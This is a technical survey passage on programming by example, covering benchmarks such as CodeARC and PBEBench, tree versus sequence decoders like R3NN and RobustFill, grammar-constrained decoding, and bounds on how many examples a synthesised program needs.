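*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a task like reconstructing a program whose source code is lost but which can still be run on any input. The model receives ten input-output pairs from a hidden Python function. It can choose new inputs and see their outputs, up to a total of 30 pairs. It can also submit a program, at most twice, to a testing tool that searches for an input on which the program and the hidden function disagree. If the tool finds one, the model sees it and can revise its program.

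The 1,114 hidden functions come from three public collections of programming exercises and are 2 to 74 lines long. Wei and colleagues tested 18 models on two versions of this set, one that keeps the functions' original names, such as `is_palindrome`, and one that calls every function `solution`.

| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, names removed |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% |
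| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 15.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 15.0% |

The models at the top write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They also used fewer queries.

Ten examples were often too few. The first program from o3-mini fitted all ten in 67.6% of cases but passed the testing tool in only 38.9%, so more than 40% of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. On the ARC puzzles, the figure was about 9%. The testing tool is stricter than a spreadsheet user would be, though, because it searches for inputs on which the model's program and the hidden function disagree. In one case, the task was to check whether all the elements of a list are different, and the model's program compared them in pairs. The tool rejected it because the hidden function raises an error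 on certain kinds of element and the model's program did not, a difference few users would mind.

The fine-tuned model in the last row was trained on transcripts from GPT-4o. With access to the code of 5,405 generated functions, GPT-4o wrote sensible queries and explanations for the smaller model to imitate. The 31% gain reported in the abstract is relative and applies to the version with names, where the score rose by 6.0 points. With the names removed, it rose by 1.3 points. The training seems to have improved the model's use of helpful names more than its ability to infer a rule from examples.

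Chan and Cotterell used an algorithm, rather than the model, to choose queries. The algorithm samples programs from the model and groups those that agree on a fixed set of inputs. It then asks for the output on the input expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which group is correct. It discards programs that disagree with the answer and stops when one group holds more than half of the total probability.

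With ten starting examples and the names removed, this raised Olmo3-7B's accuracy from 11.3% to 33.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 29.9% to 41.5%, without feedback from the testing tool. It made Ministral-8B worse. Picking queries at random gave about the same accuracy but took more rounds, so the accuracy gain seems to come less from well-chosen queries than from keeping many candidate programs and systematically eliminating them. The main weakness is that these models are overconfident. The group of programs they initially rate most probable is correct much less often than its probability implies, and the algorithm can stop before an example rules out a wrong group.

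### Results with the models of 2026

Dong and colleagues tested newer models on examples alone, with no description of the task. Their four sets of problems cover basic data operations, algorithms, geometry and tasks involving images. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a single answer per problem, averaged 36.5% over the four sets. The paper reports 44.4%, but that average leaves out the image tasks, the hardest set. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 32.2% and Qwen 3.6 Plus 30.7%.

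They then built an agent around each model. It starts with the simplest examples and adds harder ones in stages, keeping the best program so far. When a program fails, the agent gives the model the failing cases and an instruction to make the smallest change that could explain them, trying a constant before a condition and a condition before a loop. The score used to select programs also penalises length and copying the examples into the code. This raised the averages for all three models to between 55% and 59%.

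More attempts alone didn't account for the gain. In a separate comparison, the best of 40 independent samples solved 40% of the tasks, while 40 rounds of revision solved 64%. Independent sampling was enough for Li and Ellis, but it seems a poor substitute for revision on harder problems. Revision also risks patching a program until it fits the given examples but fails on new ones. Of the 42 runs of Dong and colleagues' agent that failed on held-out tests, 36 had reproduced every example they were shown. The failed programs averaged 834 characters and the successful ones 250.

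The pattern is similar when the model also receives a question in words. *DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets 136 tasks in Datalog, a language whose programs are rules for deriving new facts from known ones. The best of the six prompted models, which included GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved 75.7%, and adding an input-output example to the prompt improved results by about six points. Coding agents, which got up to four turns and saw their errors on one worked example, solved up to 86.8%. Running the code eliminated nearly all compilation failures. Most of the remaining failures were errors of meaning, many of them in recursive programs, where a relation is defined partly in terms of itself.

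Agents still struggle to reproduce hidden systems that they must explore for themselves. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild a digital circuit by applying signals to its pins and observing the results. GPT-6 Astra fully succeeded in 20 of 54 trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 21. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recreate entire programs from the executable and its documentation. As of May 2026, none of the nine models they tried had fully recreated any of them. These tasks are far larger than anything in a spreadsheet.

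On the hidden Python functions, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and o3-mini scored 52.7% in the same paper. Chan and Cotterell have since reached 41.5% with Qwen2.5-32B, which is small enough to run on one's own hardware. They tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. o3-mini's 52.7% is not a reliable estimate of the current limit, because that model is several generations behind the ones that now solve three quarters of the Datalog tasks.

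### Were the answers in the training text?

The functions in CodeARC come from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, which have been public for years along with their solutions. A model that solves one of them may be reproducing memorized code. Li and Ellis raise the same worry about their own results. Their model solved all ten functions from a well-known list benchmark, and they think many of these were plausibly in its training text.

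Wei and colleagues' version without names is a partial control. Every model did worse on it, and Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly half its score. The drop shows only how much a model relied on names. It doesn't measure memorisation, because a name like `is_palindrome` would help even a model that had never seen the exercise. The remaining score doesn't prove that the model inferred the rule either, because a model can recognise prime factorisation from [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 5] and then write out the textbook program, whatever the function is called.

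Li, Jiang and colleagues went further with their public Datalog programs, renaming the relations and generating new input data. A model therefore cannot reproduce the original file, although it could still reuse a remembered algorithm. Generated tasks avoid the problem more thoroughly, because nobody had written those particular programs down before. PBEBench uses generated string-rewriting tasks. DeepCoder's list tasks are also generated, and researchers have tried both prompted and fine-tuned language models on them. However, like RobustFill's training data, generated tasks may not resemble what people ask for.

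The drawing tasks are perhaps the best evidence against memorisation in Li and Ellis's results, since pictures converted into grids of digits are unlikely to be common in any model's training text. Their model solved 90% of these tasks, but only after fine-tuning on thousands of similar ones, so it had learned the domain rather than recalled answers or inferred rules without preparation.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim. A spreadsheet user who wants "NY" turned into "New York" benefits from a model that remembers the states, and doesn't need to care whether it has seen the exercise before. The objection is strong against the claim that a high score on public exercises shows how well a model would handle a company's own odd product codes, because the model has no memorized answers to use there.

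## Whether it helps to build the program as a syntax tree

RobustFill and general-purpose language models both write a program as a string of tokens, from left to right, but a program is also a tree. In `ToCase(Proper, GetToken(Alpha, 1))`, `ToCase` is at the top, with `Proper` and `GetToken` as its branches, and `GetToken` branches into `Alpha` and `1`. A language's grammar is a list of rules for building such trees. A decoder that applies these rules one at a time can only write syntactically valid programs, and it never has to predict a closing bracket. It is also given its exact position in the tree at each step, which a sequence decoder has to infer from the tokens so far. Building in this structure should let a network learn from less data and generalise better.

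The case against trees is mostly practical. A sequence decoder trained on millions of generated programs learns the grammar anyway, and it trains much faster than a tree decoder because trees vary in shape, which makes it hard to process many of them at once on a graphics processor.

### How R3NN grows a tree

R3NN, short for recursive-reverse-recursive neural network, is the system whose 34% RobustFill overtook. Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis*, built it for a string language in which a program joins constants and pieces of the input. One of their tasks from Excel users turns "732606129" into "0x73". With the grammar slightly simplified, so that `e` is a whole output, `f` is one piece of it and `p` is a position in the input, the network can reach the right program in six steps:

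| Step | Rule applied | Partial program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | `e` |
| 1 | `e → f + e` | `f + e` |
| 2 | `f → "0x"` | `"0x" + e` |
| 3 | `e → f` | `"0x" + f` |
| 4 | `f → SubStr(p, p)` | `"0x" + SubStr(p, p)` |
| 5 | `p → 0` | `"0x" + SubStr(0, p)` |
| 6 | `p → 2` | `"0x" + SubStr(0, 2)` |

After step 4, two holes remain. Both are `p`, so both start with the vector the network has learned for that symbol. But the left hole must be filled with 0 and the right hole with 2, so each hole's vector has to reflect its place in the tree. R3NN does this with one pass up the tree and one pass down.

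On the way up, every grammar rule has its own small network, which combines the vectors of the rule's parts into one. The network for `f → SubStr(p, p)` turns the vectors of the two holes into a vector for the `f` above them, and the network for `e → f` turns that into a vector for the `e` above it. The network for `e → f + e` combines that vector with the one for the "0x" branch. The vector at the root summarises the whole tree but doesn't represent the two holes separately.

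The downward pass starts from the summary at the root. Each rule has a second small network for this pass, which takes one vector and returns one for each part. At `SubStr`, the network returns different vectors for the left and right slots. Each hole's new vector depends on everything else in the tree, including the "0x" already in place.

The network then scores every way of filling every hole:

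z(l, r) = φ′(l) · ω(r)

P(l, r) = exp z(l, r) / Σ exp z(l′, r′)

Here φ′(l) is the new vector for hole l, ω(r) is a learned vector for rule r, and the sum runs over all holes and the rules that fit them. So the network chooses the hole and the rule together. Suppose the score is 2 for putting 0 in the left hole, 1.5 for putting 2 in the right hole, and 0 for putting either number in the other hole. Ignoring all other rules, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.07. The two likely choices lead to the same program, because it doesn't matter which hole the network fills first. After each expansion, R3NN repeats both passes on the enlarged tree.

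The system encodes the examples as a vector and attaches it to every leaf before the upward pass. It reads the input and output strings with LSTMs, then slides one encoding along the other and compares them at every offset. For the input "732606129" and output "0x73", one offset lines up the two copies of "73", which is evidence that the program copies the first two characters of the input. Attaching the vector at the root, or after the downward pass, worked less well. The sliding comparison added little, since joining the LSTM outputs without it solved 88% of generated tasks, compared with 91% for the best version.

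Parisotto and colleagues also tried an LSTM that wrote the same programs as sequences. With 100 programs sampled per task, the LSTM solved 42% of generated tasks and R3NN solved 91%. But the LSTM had to write every bracket in the tree, so a program returning "@" became `(s(e(f(ConstStr"@")ConstStr)f)e)s`, and a program of 13 rules took around 100 symbols. The LSTM also received the examples only once, as its starting state, while R3NN received them at every step. A sequence decoder with attention and a more compact notation would have been a much stronger baseline.

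### R3NN against RobustFill

Such an opponent appeared within months. Devlin and colleagues list R3NN's results on real spreadsheet tasks beside those of their own sequence decoders:

| System | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| R3NN | 23% | 34% |
| RobustFill without attention | 51% | 56% |
| RobustFill with its best attention design | 83% | 86% |

The gap in favour of sequences can't be put down to the tree, because the systems differ in so many other ways. R3NN merges the examples too early to use attention, which raised RobustFill's accuracy by about 25 points or more. R3NN's language also lacks `GetSpan`, which about a fifth of the tasks require. If the RobustFill network without attention had solved all of those tasks, the other tasks it solved would make up 31% and 36% of the whole set, which is much closer to R3NN's result.

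R3NN also trained only on programs of up to 13 rules, and 128 of its 238 real tasks need larger ones. It solved 83% of the other 110 when it could sample 2,000 programs per task. The test sets also differ. The 23% and 34% match what Parisotto and colleagues reported for those 238 tasks, whereas the RobustFill test set has 205. They count a program as successful if it gives the right outputs on the examples, which is easier than getting six held-out rows right.

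The limit of 13 rules is a disadvantage of trees, though, because the training method could not handle larger programs. R3NN was trained on fewer than two million programs in batches of eight, while RobustFill was trained on 256 million in batches of 128.

Devlin and colleagues tried a hierarchical decoder in preliminary experiments, but say in a footnote that it did not help enough to justify the computation. They give no figures. Their language may also have been unlikely to show a benefit, since its programs have so little nesting.

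### Adding the grammar to a sequence decoder

A grammar mask can also restrict a sequence decoder to valid programs. Before each token, a syntax checker adds −∞ to the score of every token that could not legally come next, so the softmax gives those tokens a probability of zero. Suppose a decoder for Karel, the robot language, has just written `while(` and gives `move` a probability of 0.6, `noMarkersPresent` 0.3 and `frontIsClear` 0.1. Only a condition can follow, so the mask removes `move`, and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

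Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, compared this with a learned syntax checker. The checker is a second LSTM that receives the program so far but not the examples, and it can only lower the scores of tokens. An extra loss term penalizes it for lowering the score of any token in a known valid program. The table shows how often the most probable program was right on all five observed grids and one held-out grid.

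| Sequence decoder | 1 million training programs | 10,000 training programs |
|---|---|---|
| No syntax information | 71.9% | 12.6% |
| Hand-written mask | 72.1% | 9.8% |
| Learned syntax | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| No syntax information, more parameters | 73.7% | 13.1% |

With a million training programs, the exact mask made almost no difference, and using the extra parameters for a larger decoder worked better than using them for a separate learned syntax checker. With 10,000 programs, the learned checker helped but the exact mask hurt. This is odd if grammar helps by ruling out invalid programs, since the exact mask does that perfectly. Bunel and colleagues suggest that the learned checker also picked up which valid programs are likely. Most of the valid tokens it wrongly penalised were rare in the training data.

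In Bunel and colleagues' experiments, the training method mattered more than syntax. They trained their decoder further with a reward for any program that gave the right outputs, not just the one the generator drew. This raised accuracy from 71.9% to 77.1% on the large data set and from 12.6% to as much as 25.3% on the small one.

### Tree decoders for other kinds of code

Better evidence for trees comes from tasks where the network receives more than input-output pairs. In *Neural Program Search*, Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018) generated about 100,000 small tasks from a few dozen homework exercises. Each task has an English description and ten tests, and its solution is a program in a Lisp-like language with a good deal of nesting. Their tree decoder, which passes information from parent to child and from each branch to the next, solved 61.0% of the test tasks. A sequence decoder with attention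 solved 54.1%.

When both systems could also search, using three of the tests to reject wrong programs, the tree decoder reached 85.8% and the sequence decoder 72.3%. The gap probably widened because every hole in a tree has a type. If a hole needs a list, the search can skip every expression that does not produce one.

*Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, rebuilds R3NN for small Haskell programs and gives the network the types of the inputs, outputs, rules and holes. With 100 programs drawn per task, adding the types raised accuracy from 37% to 48%. The data set had only 259 tasks, with programs of at most three parts. Picking rules at random solved 33%, so plain R3NN had learned very little from so few tasks, despite its built-in grammar. The thesis does not compare R3NN with a sequence decoder.

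The largest gains are in translating programs from one language to another. Chen, Liu and Song (2018), in *Tree-to-tree Neural Networks for Program Translation*, translated generated CoffeeScript programs into JavaScript and counted a translation as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. On one set of short programs, a plain sequence model got 91% right, and replacing its decoder with a tree decoder lowered this to 87%. On the corresponding set of long programs, the same change raised accuracy from 21% to 81%. A network with both a tree encoder and a tree decoder reached 97%, but without attention it got none of the long programs right.

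Much of this may not carry over to programming by example, where the input, such as a column of names, has no syntax tree. In translation, the source program has one, and each part of the new tree corresponds to a part of the source tree, so the attention mechanism only has to find the matching part.

Generating a program as a tree does not by itself guarantee valid code. *Program Language Translation Using a Grammar-Driven Tree-to-Tree Model* (2018) notes that Chen, Liu and Song's decoder can produce invalid programs because it leaves out the grammar rules. Some systems that generate code from descriptions predict grammar rules directly. *TreeGen* (2019) does this with a Transformer that chooses each rule based on the unfinished tree. *Transformer with Tree-order Encoding for Neural Program Generation* (2022) reports that giving a Transformer each token's position in the tree worked better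 than giving it the token's position in the sequence, but did not beat the best existing systems.

### Grammar in large language models

Language models with a billion or more parameters almost never make syntax errors in Python. In *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether grammar can still help such models by adding grammar rules to the vocabulary of two small open models. The modified models write a program as the list of rules that build its tree from the top down, with ordinary tokens for names and text. The network is a normal Transformer, so it avoids R3NN's problem with trees of different shapes. For comparison, they also trained the same starting models on the same ten billion or so tokens of Python as plain text. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt in HumanEval and MBPP, two public sets of short programming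 exercises described in English.

| Starting model | HumanEval, plain text | HumanEval, grammar rules | MBPP, plain text | MBPP, grammar rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | 43.9% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 50.6% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

The plain-text models made fewer than three syntax errors on these problems, so the gain must come from something other than avoiding syntax errors. Liang and colleagues argue that the tree makes small but important differences easier to detect. For example, moving a `return` four spaces to the left changes only white space in the text, but in the tree it moves the statement out of a loop.

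This is the strongest recent evidence for trees, although training on plenty of data seems to help about as much. OpenCoder, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on more than 900 billion tokens of plain text, beats both grammar models on MBPP (70.6%) but not on HumanEval (54.3%). After further training on instructions, it comes within a percentage point of the better grammar model on both benchmarks.

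Grammar masks have also come back, now called constrained decoding, because language models often write invalid code in languages that are rare in their training text. In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen3 a prompt with four worked examples and asked them to write programs in a small language for answering questions about a scene, such as how many red cubes it contains.

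| Parameters | Valid syntax with no constraint | Right answer, no constraint | Right answer, grammar mask | Right answer, grammar mask and rules of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 9% | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| 8 billion | 88% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| 14 billion | 83% | 38% | 37% | 37% |

The mask made every program valid, but it improved accuracy only for the smallest model. The larger models had apparently written invalid programs only for questions they could not answer anyway.

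The last column adds rules that a grammar mask does not enforce, such as requiring the input to a filter to be a set. The system builds a graph of the unfinished program and rejects any token that would break a rule. For the model with 14 billion parameters, this raised the share of programs that obeyed all the rules from 55% to 73% but did not change accuracy. The other 27% still broke a rule, perhaps because the decoder had reached a point from which no valid program was possible and could not backtrack. A mask needs the model's probabilities for every token, so the experiment left out closed models.

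Two other systems also enforce more than syntax. Cui and Zhao (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, point out that a model under a grammar mask can still use an undeclared variable or a database column that does not exist. Their system updates the grammar as the model writes so that it allows only names that exist at that point, which eliminates these errors for models of up to 236 billion parameters. *ChopChop* (2025) checks whether any completion of the unfinished program could satisfy a given condition, such as having correct types. Its programs satisfy such conditions more often than programs generated with a syntax-only mask.

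In programming by example, guaranteeing valid syntax helps little when the system already runs its candidate programs, because an invalid program fails at once and takes up only one place in the beam. The guarantee matters when the model has barely learned the language, as with the smallest Qwen3. It can even hinder a strong model, since GPT-5 solved more of the protocol tasks once Egolf and colleagues stopped requiring a prescribed grammar. Building a tree seems most useful for long, deeply nested programs and limited training data. Neither condition applies to RobustFill's string language, and none of these studies compared tree and sequence decoders on that language using the same examples, attention and functions. RobustFill's tests with typos didn't include a tree decoder either. Liang and colleagues' method would be the easiest to try, because it changes only the vocabulary.

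## How large the programs are and how many examples they need

A tree decoder should help most with long, nested programs, but papers measure length in different units. RobustFill was trained on programs of up to ten expressions, PCCoder on up to 12 lines, and R3NN on up to 13 grammar rules. A ten-expression program is more than twice the size of a typical 13-rule one, despite the smaller number.

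### Expressions, rules, lines and tokens

The name program joins four expressions and takes five tokens in RobustFill's vocabulary, counting a constant as one token and ignoring the markers between expressions. A Python function that does the same job by picking out runs of letters takes about thirty. The program that solves the exported software list, a task RobustFill failed, has seven expressions but takes 25 tokens, because each of its three `GetSpan` calls needs seven. A single expression takes one to about eight tokens, so a program of ten expressions can have anywhere from ten to about eighty.

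A grammar rule is a smaller unit than an expression. In the simplified grammar for "0x73", a constant takes two rules and a substring takes four. Joining two substrings with a comma and a space takes 12 rules, so R3NN's limit of 13 rules corresponds to about four expressions.

DeepCoder's lines are short but do a lot. Balog and colleagues point out that functions such as `SORT` and `COUNT` loop and branch internally, although the language itself has no loops or branches. Their four-line example keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4 and sorts them from largest to smallest. Python needs one line for this:

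```python
sorted((4 * x for x in a if x < 0), reverse=True)
```

Without library functions, C needs three loops, so a 256-token limit in C may allow less than a five-line limit in DeepCoder's language.

The number of different programs of a given size is a measure that works for any language, because a blind search would have to go through them.

| Size | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| 3 DeepCoder lines | about 2 × 10⁶ |
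| 1 RobustFill expression | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 5 DeepCoder lines | about 10¹⁰ |
| 4 RobustFill expressions | (3 × 10⁷)⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁹ |
| 10 RobustFill expressions | (3 × 10⁷)¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁷⁴ |

By this count, one RobustFill expression involves more choices than three lines of DeepCoder.

The number of possible programs overstates the difficulty when a search can find a program's parts separately. In the string language, every expression reads the original input and adds its own piece of the output. A search can therefore run each of the 30 million expressions once, record which pieces of the desired output it produces, and join the pieces end to end. This covers programs of every length with 3 × 10⁷ runs instead of 8 × 10²⁹. Devlin and colleagues also mention this kind of search, but object that many millions of runs are still a lot for one spreadsheet column.

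The parts are much harder to separate when each step changes the input to the next. *PBEBench* (Naik, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks of this type, using sequences of text replacements like those in *ReaComp*. A replacement turns one to three letters into one to three others. With 52 letters and fifty short input words, roughly 40 million replacements are possible at each step, about as many as there are RobustFill expressions. But a later replacement can erase the traces of an earlier one, and an early one can create the letters that a later one needs, so five replacements are harder to find than five RobustFill expressions.

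### How long the solved programs are

The Karel program length in the table comes from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), which sampled its own set of 50,000 random programs. They averaged 17.9 tokens, with a maximum of 44. Programs in the usual Karel benchmark may differ somewhat in length.

| System and source | Unit | Longest programs | Tasks solved | Held-out examples |
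|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustFill (Devlin and colleagues) | Expression | 10 in training | 92% of real spreadsheet tasks, with no breakdown by length | 6 |
| DeepCoder, in a copy by Zohar and Wolf | Line | 14 | 63% at 5, 11% at 8, 7% at 10, 4% at 12, 2% at 14 | None |
| PCCoder (Zohar and Wolf) | Line | 14 | 99.6% at 5, 91% at 8, 74% at 10, 67% at 12, 60% at 14 | None |
| Execution-guided network on Karel (Chen and colleagues) | Token | About 44 | 86%, with no breakdown by length | 1 |
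| LaSynth on C (Chen and colleagues) | Token | 256 | 55% overall | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b on PBEBench (Naik and colleagues) | Replacement | 20 | 100% at 2, 84% at 10, 50% at 15, 5% at 20 | None |
| GPT-5 on PBEBench (Naik and colleagues) | Replacement | 30 | 34% at 20, 14% at 25, 5% at 30 | None |

DeepCoder's own tests used programs of at most five lines. In the two rows from Zohar and Wolf, each system had up to 5,000 seconds per task. The PCCoder network had trained on programs of up to 12 lines, so only the 14-line tasks exceeded that length.

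In the rows with no held-out examples, a task counts as solved when the program fits the examples it was given. Zohar and Wolf defend this standard for lists because finding any program that fits is already hard. They agree that it would be too easy for strings, because a program can turn any string into any other by inserting and deleting characters. Even for lists, a program can fit the examples without being the right one, so 60% at 14 lines is an upper limit on how often PCCoder found the right program.

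The lengths are also upper limits, because a task generated from 14 random lines can often be solved by a shorter program. Most of PCCoder's programs were as long as the generated ones at five and eight lines, but they were commonly shorter for longer tasks. Chen and colleagues found the same in Karel, where their network solved nearly half of the tasks with programs that had no loops or conditions, although many programs in the benchmark contain both.

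Zenkner and colleagues list every DeepCoder program up to five lines and record the shortest solutions of each task. They count a task as a five-line task only if no shorter program solves it. Listing every program is practical at five lines, where there are about 10¹⁰ programs, but not at 14 lines.

PBEBench gave the language models several attempts per task, 32 for gpt-oss-120b and four for GPT-5. With a single attempt, GPT-5 still solved 94% of tasks with ten replacements. At length 20, the paper's text reports that GPT-5 solved 44% with four attempts, but its detailed results show 34% with four and 44% with eight. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably handle longer programs before their accuracy collapses.

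The collapse comes more from the length of the sequence than from the difficulty of any one step. Naik and colleagues tested this by giving models the two to five correct replacements for each task in the wrong order. GPT-5 restored a working order 99.7% of the time, but several models without long reasoning did so only about a third of the time. Of the task features Naik and colleagues analysed, the number of replacements was the strongest predictor of failure.

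### Programs that cannot run until they are finished

PCCoder owes its results at 14 lines largely to running each line before choosing the next. A half-written C program can't run, so LaSynth, the system that Chen and colleagues built for C, learns a substitute for the missing results. Alongside the decoder's state h, it keeps a vector Î, which represents the input that the rest of the program still has to turn into the output. At the start, Î is the true input. For each token p, the system computes

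(hₜ, pₜ) = Decoder(hₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁; Îₜ₋₁, O)

Îₜ = Executor(Îₜ₋₁, hₜ)

where O is the wanted output. In a list program that starts by subtracting 2, for example, Î should ideally represent the list with 2 already subtracted once the decoder has written the tokens for that step, which makes the remaining job easier.

The correct value of Î isn't available in the middle of an unfinished loop, so training checks Î only at the end of the program. After the last token of the known program, Î should match O, and the size of the mismatch is part of the training error.

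Chen and colleagues tested LaSynth on random C functions that change a list of small integers by adding and subtracting. At least half of the functions contain a `for` loop. To count as correct, a program had to produce the right output for five given examples and five held-out ones.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LaSynth | 55.2% |
| LaSynth with the executor applied only at the end | 42.9% |
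| LaSynth without the executor | 38.6% |
| RobustFill's design, trained on the same data | 37.6% |

Almost all of LaSynth's gain over RobustFill came from the executor, mostly from updating Î at every token. A larger RobustFill network did no better than the standard one. Chen and colleagues report accuracy by program length only in a graph, where LaSynth stays fairly accurate on long programs while the other networks' accuracy drops sharply.

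Partial programs can run in Karel, so LaSynth's learned estimate can be compared with real execution there. LaSynth solved 83.7% of tasks, a network that ran its partial programs solved 86.0%, and Bunel and colleagues' decoder, which used neither an estimate nor execution, solved 77.1%. The estimate gave about three quarters of the benefit of running the code. This is encouraging for languages like C, although these C functions are much simpler than most real ones, with no library calls and no numbers outside −4 to 4.

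### The sizes that real tasks need

Devlin and colleagues print four spreadsheet tasks drawn at random from their test set, along with the programs their network found. The programs have one, two, three and four expressions. One of them only has to add a missing bracket to codes such as "[CPT-101":

```
GetSpan("[", 1, Start, Number, 1, End)
"]"
```

Two of the failures printed in the RobustFill paper involve longer programs. The program for the phone numbers has seven expressions, and the failed attempt at the exported software list has eight, although seven are enough. More than half of R3NN's real tasks needed over 13 rules, which suggests larger programs, but R3NN's language lacks `GetSpan`, so the same task can take more pieces. The evidence is thin, but RobustFill's training limit of ten expressions seems more than enough for most spreadsheet tasks.

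Ordinary code is larger. The hidden Python functions in CodeARC run from 2 to 74 lines, and a typical line of Python contains more tokens than a RobustFill expression. Balog and colleagues compare the tasks that DeepCoder solves to the simplest problems on programming-competition websites. Of the systems in the table, only PBEBench's two language models have been shown to find programs of a few dozen interacting steps from examples, and they fail on most tasks that need more than 20 replacements.

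### How many examples a program needs

Even a perfect search would run into a second limit, because a few examples cannot single out one program among 10³⁰. A standard result from learning theory gives a number of examples that is always enough. Let H be the set of programs the system may return, and |H| its size. Suppose the system returns any program that fits m random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs if

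m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

The argument takes three steps:

1. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| such programs, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| · e^(−εm).
3. Setting this chance to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

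Setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 allows one wrong row in ten and a 5% chance of doing worse. For programs with one RobustFill expression, ln |H| is 17.2, so the bound is 10 × (17.2 + 3.0), or about 200 examples. Each additional expression adds 172 examples, so the bound is about 720 for four expressions and about 1,750 for ten. A spreadsheet user typically gives between one and four examples.

The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. For a choice between just two programs, the formula gives 37, although the single row for "Frank Lee (123)" distinguishes "the last run of letters" from "everything after the last space". The formula has to cover the worst case, in which the two programs differ on just over a tenth of all inputs and the random examples may include none of those inputs.

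The bound based on ln |H| treats every program in H as equally plausible. Chan and Cotterell's bound replaces ln |H| with ln(1/P), where P is the program's prior probability, so a program with a higher prior probability needs fewer examples. The two bounds are the same when every program has the same prior.

Both assume random examples, but users don't choose rows at random. Someone who fills in the first four rows of a sorted column may provide four nearly identical examples. Generated benchmarks often provide more informative examples than most users would. For every Karel program, Bunel and colleagues draw many grids and keep six that together reach every condition in the program.

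### A synthesiser that counts the remaining programs

*SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) is a tool that applies the bound during synthesis. It draws examples one at a time, counts the programs that still fit, and puts that count into the formula in place of |H|. Once the formula requires few enough further examples, the tool draws them and returns any program that fits all the examples.

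The tool can count programs without listing them, using the same kind of graph that FlashFill builds. It adds the counts for alternative ways to produce the same piece of the output and multiplies the counts for successive pieces. For the row that turns "Laura Jane Jones" into "Jones, Laura", there are five ways to produce "Jones" and four to produce "Laura", which makes 20 programs if the comma and the space are constants.

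One of their tasks is to take a string such as "0E-E 2 u7kuZ85" and put commas between the first four words. The number of programs that fit falls as follows:

| Examples seen | Programs that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 5 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 7 | 216 |
| 8 to 10 | 144 |
| 11 | 36 |
| 12 | 18 |

After one example, the formula required 2,018 more examples for an error of at most 5% with 98% confidence. After 12 examples, it required 137 more, for a total of 149. Wang and colleagues prove that their rule for when to stop counting never uses more than twice as many examples as the best possible rule of its kind.

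In the table, four examples ruled out all but a tiny fraction of the programs that fitted the first one, but 304,128 programs remained, and the examples gave no basis for choosing among them. After two examples, Wang and colleagues' synthesiser returned a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because the first word happened to have two characters in both. It was still returning wrong programs after nine examples.

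Wang and colleagues' tool found the intended program for 14 of 16 data-cleaning tasks, using 197 examples on average. The same synthesiser found none when given four random examples and no count. FlashFill, which has a similar language, solved 92% of RobustFill's spreadsheet tasks from four examples. Much of the gap probably comes from FlashFill's ranking of programs, because Wang and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about which programs people want. The tasks also differ, and FlashFill's developers had worked from those spreadsheets.

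Filling in 197 rows by hand is too much work for someone who wants a program to fill in the rest. Wang and colleagues have other uses in mind, such as reverse engineering, where an existing program can supply as many outputs as the tool needs.

### More examples for the same network

Devlin and colleagues varied the number of observed examples they gave to RobustFill. Generalisation accuracy rose with more examples, much more clearly with a beam size of 100 than with a beam size of 1. The share of tasks for which the network found any program consistent with the observed examples stayed roughly flat. They had not known which way this share would move, since each additional example rules out some programs but also gives the network more information. The two effects seem to have cancelled out. The extra examples did not help the network find a consistent program, but they made it more likely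 that such a program was the right one.

PBEBench measures only whether a program fits the given examples, and more examples did not improve the results. gpt-oss-120b solved 62.5% of tasks with up to five replacements when each task had five examples, and 55.4% of a similar set when each had 50. Naik and colleagues suggest that the examples became less informative, since each replacement changed 31% of the words in the small sets and 14% in the large ones. The drop may also be partly because a program that has to fit 50 words can go wrong in more places than one that has to fit five. Accuracy on held-out words might well have risen with more examples.

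### Choosing among the programs that fit

Balog and colleagues divide programming by example into a search problem, finding programs that fit the examples, and a ranking problem, choosing one of them. The choice of language affects ranking too. In a language without conditionals, a program has to treat every row the same way, so fewer programs fit the examples and ranking is easier.

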